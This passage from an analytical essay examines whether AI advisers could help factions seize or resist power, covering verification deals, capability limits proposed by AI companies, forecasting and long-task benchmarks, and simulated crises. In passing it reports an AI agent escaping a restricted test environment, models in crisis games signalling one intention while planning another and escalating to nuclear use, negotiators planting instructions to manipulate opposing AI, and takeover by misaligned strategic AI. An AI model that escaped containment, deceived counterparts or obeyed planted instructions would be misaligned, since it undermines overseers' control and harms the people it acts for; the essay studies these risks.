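Rivals need to trust each other less when they can check whether the other side is keeping a deal. The engineer Eric Drexler expects AI to make such checks far more practical. His *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* starts from "implementation capacity", the ability to design, build and deploy complex systems quickly and on a large scale. With enough of it, rival powers could build huge defences while verifying that nobody was building the means to attack. Defence would not have to be cheaper than attack, because under a verified agreement there would be far more defence than attack.

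Drexler argues that this changes which policies are rational. No state can predict how a war between armies with advanced AI would go, so a state that tries to win an arms race risks its own survival. It may gain more from a secure share of a much richer world than from a chance of dominating it.

In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler illustrates this with a table of payoffs. Two states that cooperate get 95 each. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. If both seek it, each could gain or lose a lot. Drexler thinks well-informed states that trusted each other would cooperate. He blames their failure to do so on ignorance of what AI makes possible, institutions organised around winning, and distrust.

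With these payoffs, a state gets 100 by betraying a cooperative rival and only 95 by cooperating, so distrust makes sense unless there are inspections. Suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability q, and that the arms race that follows detection is worth 0 on average. Cheating is then worth 100(1 − q), which is less than 95 if q is above 5%, so even poor inspections would be enough to make cooperation the better choice.

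This result depends on the small difference between 95 and 100, which Drexler bases on material welfare. He admits that this measure may undervalue the joy of crushing an enemy or recovering sacred land. Factions fighting over one government probably have more to gain from cheating. If cooperation is worth only 50 to a faction, inspectors need more than a 50% chance of catching it cheating.

Suppose a peace deal requires an army to keep its weapons in 200 sealed depots, and a general who wanted to cheat would have to open five. Inspectors who visit ten depots at random have a 23% chance of finding at least one of the five, and they would have to visit 26 for that chance to pass 50%. If the same inspectors could cover 26 depots with AI, the AI would make an agreement possible without strengthening either side against the other.

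If a rival will not consider such an agreement, Drexler suggests applying pressure, preferably through what the economist Thomas Schelling called warnings, which describe what somebody would do anyway. For example, a union leader might tell a general that dockers will stay at home if soldiers occupy the port. This is a warning if the dockers would be frightened enough to stay at home without being told to. The general has less reason to suspect a bluff than if the leader had threatened a strike that would harm the union badly.

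Drexler's argument is about great powers and is supported by reasoning, not tests. It is harder to apply within a country, because much of the capacity he describes consists of labour and factories, which a government may have and its opponents may lack. The government may also employ the inspectors. Drexler suggests that AI systems with different biases could check one another, but this would help with the inspection problem only if the opposition's systems also had access to the depots.

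### Organising a majority

Easier coordination should help a dispersed majority more than a small group of officers, who can already meet in one room. Suppose a governing party has 40% of the vote in every district, and three opposition parties have 25%, 20% and 15%. If the candidate with the most votes wins, the governing party takes every seat. The opposition could take every seat instead if two of its parties withdrew in each district and their voters backed the third. Advisers could work out a fair division of the districts, and the parties could file all their withdrawals at the same time, so that none had to go first and trust the others to follow.

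Hungary's opposition did something similar without AI. Six parties held primaries before the 2022 election and ran one joint candidate in each of the 106 districts, but Fidesz still won two-thirds of the seats. Coordination can help parties win when most voters already support them, but it cannot create that support.

Parties also have to agree on what they want, and some experimental evidence suggests that AI can help. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler et al., 2024) tested the Habermas Machine, a system from Google DeepMind. Members of a small group each wrote down their opinion on a political question. The system drafted statements, predicted how each member would rank them, and put forward the one with the broadest predicted support. It then revised the statement in response to the members' criticism. The experiments had 5,734 participants in all.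 Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards.

AI systems can also bargain on people's behalf. Vaccaro and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which bargained with one another more than 100,000 times. Warmer negotiators did better overall, while dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants tried to manipulate the opposing AI by planting instructions in their messages, a tactic that a faction's adviser might also face.

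Nobody in these experiments stood to lose an army or go to prison. The results make it more plausible that AI could help factions find a deal, but they provide little evidence about whether a president would keep it after he became stronger.

### Making AI a better strategist on purpose

Some people hope that better strategic judgement would itself lead to restraint. Wei Dai's 2026 proposal, *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, responds to a worry about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build ever more capable successors. A sufficiently competent AI system might realise that this was too dangerous because it did not know how to give its successors the right goals. It could then help people agree on a worldwide pause.

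Dai had previously hoped to make AI better at philosophy. Like philosophy, strategy gets little feedback from reality and training depends on human judgement, but Dai thinks strategy may be easier to teach because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and AI systems can build on simpler kinds that are easier to train. He also prefers AI that persuades people to pause over AI that refuses to do the research, since companies could probably train the refusals away.

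The proposal works only if the AI systems have good goals. Dai warns that if they don't, better strategy would help them take over. A commenter thought a moderately misaligned system would be far worse if it were very good at strategy than if it were incompetent, but expected this competence to improve anyway. Another pointed out that many people already think it unwise to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) right now, but they can't coordinate the world.

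Factions could have the same problem. Two advisers might correctly warn a president and a general that a split in the army would ruin them both, but each man would still have to believe that the other had received and accepted the warning. One commenter thought that such trusted advice would require deliberate auditing and institution-building, which better AI models would not bring by themselves.

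### What sharing access can and cannot prevent

Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing strategic abilities widely. Whether that would prevent a takeover depends on what the defenders can do with the same abilities. Suppose a takeover requires a competence of 100, and defenders can reliably stop it once they reach 150. Without advanced AI, every faction has a competence of 50.

| Competence with advanced AI | If one faction has it | If everyone has it |
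|---|---|---|
| 90 | No faction can take over | No faction can take over |
| 120 | One faction can, and nobody can stop it | Any faction can, and nobody can stop it |
| 160 | One faction can, and nobody can stop it | Defenders can stop any attempt |

At 160, sharing makes the takeover fail. At 120, sharing removes the first faction's lead, but a takeover is still feasible and more factions can attempt it. If there are ten factions, each with an independent 5% chance of trying in a given year, sharing raises the chance that at least one tries from 5% to 40%. Sharing could still be the better choice if the faction with the monopoly was unusually dangerous, which in this example means more than 40% likely to try that year.

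Davidson and colleagues account for this kind of risk with other abilities. They would give hacking abilities to people who protect critical systems before giving them to everyone else, and they would never share military abilities widely.

Giving defenders a head start in strategy too might help between 100 and 150. Courts, election officials and legislators from every party could use it to find loopholes and prepare their responses. But this is harder to arrange than a head start for software companies, because in an executive takeover the attacker may be the government, which may also decide who gets access.

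Davidson and colleagues also want developers to train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups. An AI adviser trained this way could help an election commission protect a vote but refuse to help officers close parliament. Everyone could then have the same adviser without becoming equally able to seize power. These rules would do less to stop a leader who took over through lawful votes, which is how Fidesz made many of its changes in Hungary. And if only one person could remove the rules, that person would have the monopoly that shared access was supposed to prevent.

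OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* argues that power is badly balanced if any malicious individual can easily harm millions of people, and also if individuals lack broad access to AI and control over it.

### Limits for every developer

Limits on all AI developers could keep every faction below the threshold for a takeover. In the example, a limit of 90 would prevent the takeover whether or not anyone shared access.

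On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that companies agree on common limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. To go past each limit, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards, and the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what AI models do. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the proposal did not specify where to set the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

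OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probabilities q_1 to q_N to the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln q_1 + … + ln q_N) / N).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8. (In practice, models predict pieces of words, called tokens.) The logarithm of perplexity is called the loss. A week before the proposal, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, made the case for perplexity as a measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He argues that most of what AI can do comes from learning to predict a very large body of text. He published OpenAI's own scores, although they give competitors a clearer idea of its progress.

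Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from text, and misses what the model gains from reinforcement learning afterwards. He also compared several OpenAI models, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on the reply. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's measure of overall ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first.

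Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training so the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. His third is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models unintended goals. He would also track models' overall ability after training, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

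OpenAI's own figures support the first objection. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi (2026) notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all the progress between those releases. He still finds the measure useful for comparing models from one company, but warns that differences in data and in how models divide text into tokens make comparisons between companies difficult.

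None of these measures tests strategic competence directly. A commenter on Dai's proposal expected strategic competence to follow general ability fairly closely, in which case a good limit on general ability would restrict both. But a limit set relative to people could rise as AI advisers made people more capable. The difficulty of preparing a thousand decrees does not rise with human ability, so a limit could satisfy OpenAI's principles and still allow an AI capable enough for a takeover.

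Limits on each model's capability would also do little about thresholds that depend on the amount of labour, because a government that wants to overload the courts can run a thousand copies of a permitted model. They would not prevent takeovers that people can already carry out without AI. And they could prevent useful actions, such as finding the seven packages that every party in a civil war would accept.

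Slower progress would probably help defenders more, because they could use the time to pass laws, repair loopholes and agree on standing orders for an emergency. But OpenAI's test for passing the first limit is incomplete for this purpose, because people might be able to monitor an AI system well while their courts still couldn't keep up with a government that used it.

Any agreement on limits would have a commitment problem of its own. Each company might prefer that all of them stop, but fear stopping alone. OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from a restricted test environment, and that the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access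 comparable to its own risk assessment teams'. They would monitor how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.

Reliable checks matter even more for limits than for sharing. If every company stopped at 90 except one that secretly went on to 120, a faction with access to that company's AI could carry out the takeover, and everyone else would have agreed not to build the systems they needed to catch up.

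## What planning cannot do, and what AI systems can do now

A limit on AI capability matters only if better planning could get a faction over a threshold. One reason to doubt that it could is that factions rarely fail for lack of a plan. The soldiers who rose up in Niamey needed more of the army on their side, and Hungary's six united opposition parties needed more voters.

*6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals*, an essay that is hopeful about building AI strategists, makes a similar point about companies. Most executives spend less than a fifth of their time on high-level strategy, and many companies do well because they have a monopoly or get a long list of details right, so improving a company's strategy by 20% might raise its profits by only 0.5%. That figure is a guess, but the reasoning also applies to politics. When leaders make bad decisions, it is often because they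 are stubborn or have a conflict of interest, and they ignored someone who had already recommended the right move.

However, better planning can have a small average effect and still be decisive for the few factions that lack nothing else. Suppose 1,000 factions want to seize power, of which 995 lack troops, money or support and five lack only a workable plan. Giving all of them excellent advisers would raise the overall success rate from zero to at most 0.5%, but that could mean new rulers in up to five countries.

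The minimum competence an action requires depends on how much money and staff a faction has. Better planning therefore makes the action possible only if the faction already has enough of both, or if its plan needs less. An adviser can also help a faction raise money or recruit, but this takes time. A party that needs $10 million and raises $1 million a month has to wait ten months. Good advice might cut that to five months, but probably not to a week.

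### Weisiger's argument about war

The political scientist Alex Weisiger makes the most relevant case against expecting too much from intelligence in a conflict. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he asks what a country would gain in war from being the first to have AGI. It could make better and faster decisions, but he expects both advantages to help less than people assume.

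Better decisions help less because opponents learn to be unpredictable. In September 2019, Republicans in North Carolina's House of Representatives overrode the governor's budget veto on a morning when most Democrats were absent. An opposition party facing this risk might be able to get all its members to attend on only 15 of the next 20 sitting days. If it chooses those days at random and keeps them secret, a speaker planning a surprise vote has a 25% chance of picking a day when the party is short of members. Even the best possible adviser could not improve those odds without finding out which days the party had chosen.

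Even brilliant plans usually depend on luck. Germany conquered France in 1940 by deceiving the Allies about where its main attack would come. If French and British generals had realized this sooner and sent forces to the Ardennes, they could have cut off and surrounded the German army. Weisiger writes that AGI might find the best gamble available, but it would still be a gamble. He also expects a new military AI to have blind spots that opponents would look for.

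Well-prepared defences limit what a clever attacker can do. Modern firepower destroys troops that gather in one place, and defenders can hide, spread out and give up ground to gain time. A perfect simulation might find the way through with the fewest losses, but many soldiers would still die taking it. Weisiger thought AI was most likely to outperform people in cyberattacks, though even there it cannot reliably reach computers disconnected from every network. The attacks of autumn 2026 are consistent with this view, since AI made attackers much faster but ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks.

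Supply limits how much an army can gain from making decisions faster. In Ukraine, each side answered the other's drones with jamming and nets. Any weapon that works well becomes a target, so an army has to keep replacing its best equipment. An army that has 1,200 drones, loses 100 a day and receives 60 will run out in 30 days, however quickly its AI makes decisions.

Finally, winning a war does not make people obey. The United States had more than enough military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but couldn't impose the kind of government it wanted. Weisiger doubts that any message, however well written, would persuade soldiers or citizens to act against their core interests. They might resist harder if they suspected it was AI propaganda.

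In the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon similarly argues that AGI would not let a country safely destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear arsenal in a first strike. The task is extremely complex, nobody can test the plan under real conditions, and the defender can use decoys and randomise. Coup plotters cannot test their plan either, because they cannot rehearse it on the army they hope to win over.

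### How far the argument applies to factions

Weisiger is writing about a country that has AGI when its opponent doesn't. If even that lead brings limited gains, giving every side equally good advice might change very little, though not all of his points apply equally well to a struggle inside one country.

The point about randomising applies fully. If both parties in the attendance example have excellent advisers, the opposition's adviser will tell it to randomise, and the speaker's chance will be 25%. Good advice on both sides would then protect the opposition, because without an adviser it might have been missing members every Friday, and the speaker might have noticed.

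Weisiger expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even stronger, but this matters less for parliaments and ministries, because few have prepared to resist their own army. Staff at South Korea's National Assembly used furniture and fire extinguishers to resist soldiers. Defenders could prepare better in future, but a government planning an executive takeover would control many of the preparations.

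Supply would limit both sides in a civil war that lasted months, but it would hardly affect a coup that ended within a night. A leader who rules by decree also needs few weapons.

The need for obedience is the most important of Weisiger's limits for factions, though usurpers at home have an easier task than foreign occupiers. Usurpers start with police, judges and officials who are used to taking orders from whoever holds the office, and they don't face resistance to foreign rule. These advantages were enough for Chun Doo-hwan in South Korea in 1980, but in 2024 President Yoon had full legal command of the army there and still couldn't get a general to drag lawmakers out of parliament.

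Leaders can still overestimate AI despite these limits. In the same collection as Fearon's paper, Karl Mueller points out that decisions depend on what leaders believe about a technology, whatever it can really do. A government that wrongly believed its generals had found a foolproof plan might arrest them and so provoke the revolt it feared.

### What an adviser cannot know

Some events are hard to predict because small causes have large effects. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather with the number 0.506 instead of 0.506127, and the forecast soon bore no resemblance to the original. In such systems, which scientists call chaotic, errors grow exponentially. If d is the time an error takes to double, a forecast that starts with an error of δ stays useful until the error reaches Δ, after a time of

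d × log₂(Δ/δ).

If the doubling time d is one month, an error of 1% grows to 50% in a little under six months. Making the initial measurements a thousand times more precise delays this by only ten months.

Nobody has measured d for politics, and many political events, such as the date of the next election, are not chaotic. But sudden revolts can look much like chaos. In December 2010, a Tunisian street vendor set himself on fire after officials confiscated his goods. President Ben Ali, who had ruled for 23 years, fled four weeks later. A good adviser might have known that Tunisia was unstable, but it could hardly have predicted the vendor's act or the month of the revolt.

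An adviser may also lack the facts needed to answer the question. Suppose ten colonels have similar records, friendships and public statements, and seven of them would stay loyal in a coup. The best prediction for each colonel is that he would stay loyal, which will be wrong for three of them. A smarter adviser would do no better without more information, such as a colonel's private messages. If a colonel hasn't made up his mind, that information may not exist yet.

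Factions that plan years ahead would also have to predict progress in AI, including how good their rivals' AI advisers will be. Forecasters have a poor record on this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical events, underestimated it most, along with the general public. The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives an example in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In summer 2026, top forecasters put the chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year at 5%. AI solved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November.

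### Adapting instead of predicting

A long plan does not require an exact forecast if the planner can correct the plan along the way. Suppose a prime minister has a majority of three seats and wants to keep it for three years. Deaths, scandals and defections move the government's support up or down by about one seat in a typical month. If nobody responds, support will typically have moved by √36, or six seats, after 36 months, and there is a 31% chance that the majority will be gone.

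If the prime minister's party corrects half of any departure from the target each month, for instance by courting independents, the typical error never grows beyond

1 / √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 1.15 seats.

The chance that the prime minister lacks a majority at the end of the three years falls to about 0.5%. The prime minister achieves this without predicting any of the scandals, by noticing each loss soon and having something to offer the next independent.

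Chaos and missing information limit a coup more than they limit an executive takeover. A leader who removes checks over ten years can try something, see who objects, and try something else. Coup plotters who have one night discover most of their mistakes too late to correct them. The leader's opponents also have many chances to adapt over ten years, but they first have to agree that something is wrong, while the leader already knows the plan.

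### How fast organisations change

Even if an adviser could handle all of this, an organisation would have to change its habits to use it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to become a transformative technology and to keep improving quickly, but they argue that human and organisational change will determine how fast it affects society. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. Given this bottleneck, they ask how people could test drugs faster. They also value existing institutions as a source of stability, but think these need serious reform.

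Reports from companies support their view. Businesses are spending billions of dollars on AI tools for their staff, but executives told Axios that most companies have not worked out what to do next (Peck, 2026, *AI's anti-change agents*). Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, hears much the same from executives on both sides of the Atlantic. *The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) reports that in almost every company a few teams of two or three people have become ten to a hundred times more productive, while the company as a whole has not. When a firm gives 10,000 employees a powerful AI, each of them gets a private account, but the firm gains no advantage as an organisation.

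If this is right, most factions will take years to benefit from good advisers, which makes sudden change less likely. But it also suggests that factions with equal access to advisers will not gain equally from them. A group of five officers is about the size of the teams Mollick describes, while a parliament, a court system or a coalition of opposition parties is more like the companies around those teams. Mollick's evidence comes from conversations with executives, and a tiny team inside a company relies on the rest of the company for money and customers. Still, the bottleneck that Kapoor and colleagues describe would slow a broad defence more than a small conspiracy, as a response floor does.

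### Forecasting against professionals

Researchers have tested some parts of strategic competence much better than others, and forecasting best of all. Metaculus, a forecasting website, regularly compares a team of professional forecasters with a team of the best AI systems, or bots. In summer 2026, ten professionals beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time (p = 0.935).

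The bots had trailed the professionals by about 11 points in the third quarter of 2024, 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in spring 2026. The scale is logarithmic, so a gap of 20 points means the bots gave roughly 18% less probability than the professionals to what happened, and a gap of 0.26 points means they gave about 0.3% less.

The best people still beat the best individual bots. Four of the ten professionals scored higher than every bot, although professionals took only six of the top ten individual places, down from nine the season before. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI systems held five of the top ten places in August in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. He also notes that AI agents had become statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on another test, ForecastBench. A year earlier,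 he had written that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions.

Prediction is most directly relevant to secret coordination, where plotters must guess who would report them, and to the search for agreements, where negotiators must guess what each party would accept. But most questions in these forecasting contests are about whether something will happen, such as whether a minister will resign by March, while a faction wants to predict the effect of its own actions, such as whether the minister will resign if it offers him a post as ambassador.

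Alexander calls such questions conditional forecasts. About a year before his essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts there told him they expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters.

A faction also needs to separate cause from coincidence. Ministers who are offered embassies may resign more often only because parties make such offers to ministers who are already unhappy. An AI system could forecast every combination of the relevant facts and compare cases that differ only in the offer. Ten yes-or-no facts produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI system. At least one company tries something like this, though nobody has studied how well it works. The institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer game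 about building a civilisation, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

Nobody in these forecasting contests tries to mislead the forecaster about a particular question, but a general deciding whether to join a coup has strong reasons to mislead anyone trying to predict that decision.

### Long tasks

The ability to carry out a long plan also has a well-known measure, METR's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that an AI system completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced it. By March 2026, METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. The 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had guessed in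 January that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow from 40 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours in about 20 months.

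The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the measurements of how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. A horizon measured as a five-day working week might then be about two working days or more than eleven. At the current pace, though, horizons grow by a factor of 2.3 in a little over four months, so the error matters little for forecasts of what AI will be able to do in a few years.

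Equal steps on METR's scale can differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 software tasks. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the next tenfold step, from 30 minutes to five hours.

In the newest results, AI did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable results and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly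 rejected the resulting papers.

### Large teams of agents

One person may direct a whole team of AI agents as strategic advisers. Mollick describes small groups using AI to quickly finish work that used to take dozens of people months.

This is relevant to making many institutional moves at once, where a faction also has to divide a huge job into parts, do them in the right order and make sure they fit together. Such teams could probably draft 60 measures a month, with the supporting documents, so this threshold looks closer than the others.

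Drafting measures does not show what will happen when they are carried out. AI agents that write software can run it and see at once whether it works, but a ministry may learn that two of its decrees contradict each other only when a court or an official points it out. No program can confirm that a governor will enforce either decree.

Adding agents also doesn't always help. In the Metaculus comparison, a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, while the ten best bots nearly matched the professionals. A faction with many advisers would still need to know which ones to listen to.

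### Simulated crises and negotiations

Games are the closest researchers have come to testing AI against people who resist. In 2022, Meta's system Cicero played 40 online games of Diplomacy, in which seven players negotiate privately and then move their armies simultaneously. Players can break their promises. Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. It combined a language model much weaker than today's with a separate program that planned its moves.

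In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. The models reasoned about what their opponents believed and sometimes signalled one intention while planning another. They also used nuclear weapons in nearly all the games, and none ever surrendered. Mazarr's models also drifted towards conflict, so a model that reasons well about a rival may still judge badly when to stop escalating.

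These results are relevant to secret coordination and new agreements, which both require a faction to judge whom it can trust, and to crises in which two sides have equally able advisers. But a player who betrays an ally in Diplomacy risks only a game, and a model suffers no real harm when it loses a simulated city. Players also know from the rules which moves are possible. In a real crisis, much of the skill is in thinking of a move the other side did not know was available, such as broadcasting live from a car on the way to parliament.

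### Consistency

One foolish mistake can ruin a secret plan, so an adviser's worst answers may matter more than its average ones. METR's 50% horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, and Ord warned that nobody has a firm estimate of the length that AI can complete 99% of the time.

A faction that tested its adviser only once on each kind of problem could easily overestimate it. Most tests also don't include an opponent who looks for questions the model gets wrong. Rival factions would have good reason to look for them, particularly if they used the same model and could test it themselves.

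### Checkable results and people who resist

As Davidson expected, AI has improved fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because developers can then train it by rewarding success. Some political work can be checked too. A program can verify that a nomination form is complete, and a party can show two leaflets to 2,000 voters and see which changes more minds. But a planner can learn only once whether a general will obey an illegal order, and trying to find out may change the answer.

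*6 (Potential) Misconceptions about AI Intellectuals* doubts that this difference will hold AI back for long. AI has also become better at parts of programming that are hard to check, such as writing simple and elegant code. The essay suggests testing strategic ability by having AI predict what experts would conclude after careful thought, or by having it play strategy games. A commenter on the essay proposes recording an AI system's strategic advice now and having whichever AI is most trusted in ten years grade it. That might be a fair test, but by then the power struggle the advice was meant for would be long over.

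AI learned to play chess far better than any person by playing against copies of itself, but this method works less well when success depends on human cooperation. A system that learns only from its own games can develop habits that people do not share or understand. Meta therefore also trained Cicero on records of human play, including about 40,000 Diplomacy games with the players' messages. There is much less to learn from about coups, because Powell and Thyne list only 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, and for most of them nobody wrote down what the officers said to one another beforehand. An adviser could learn something from trials, memoirs and histories, but these contain mainly what the participants were willing to admit afterwards.
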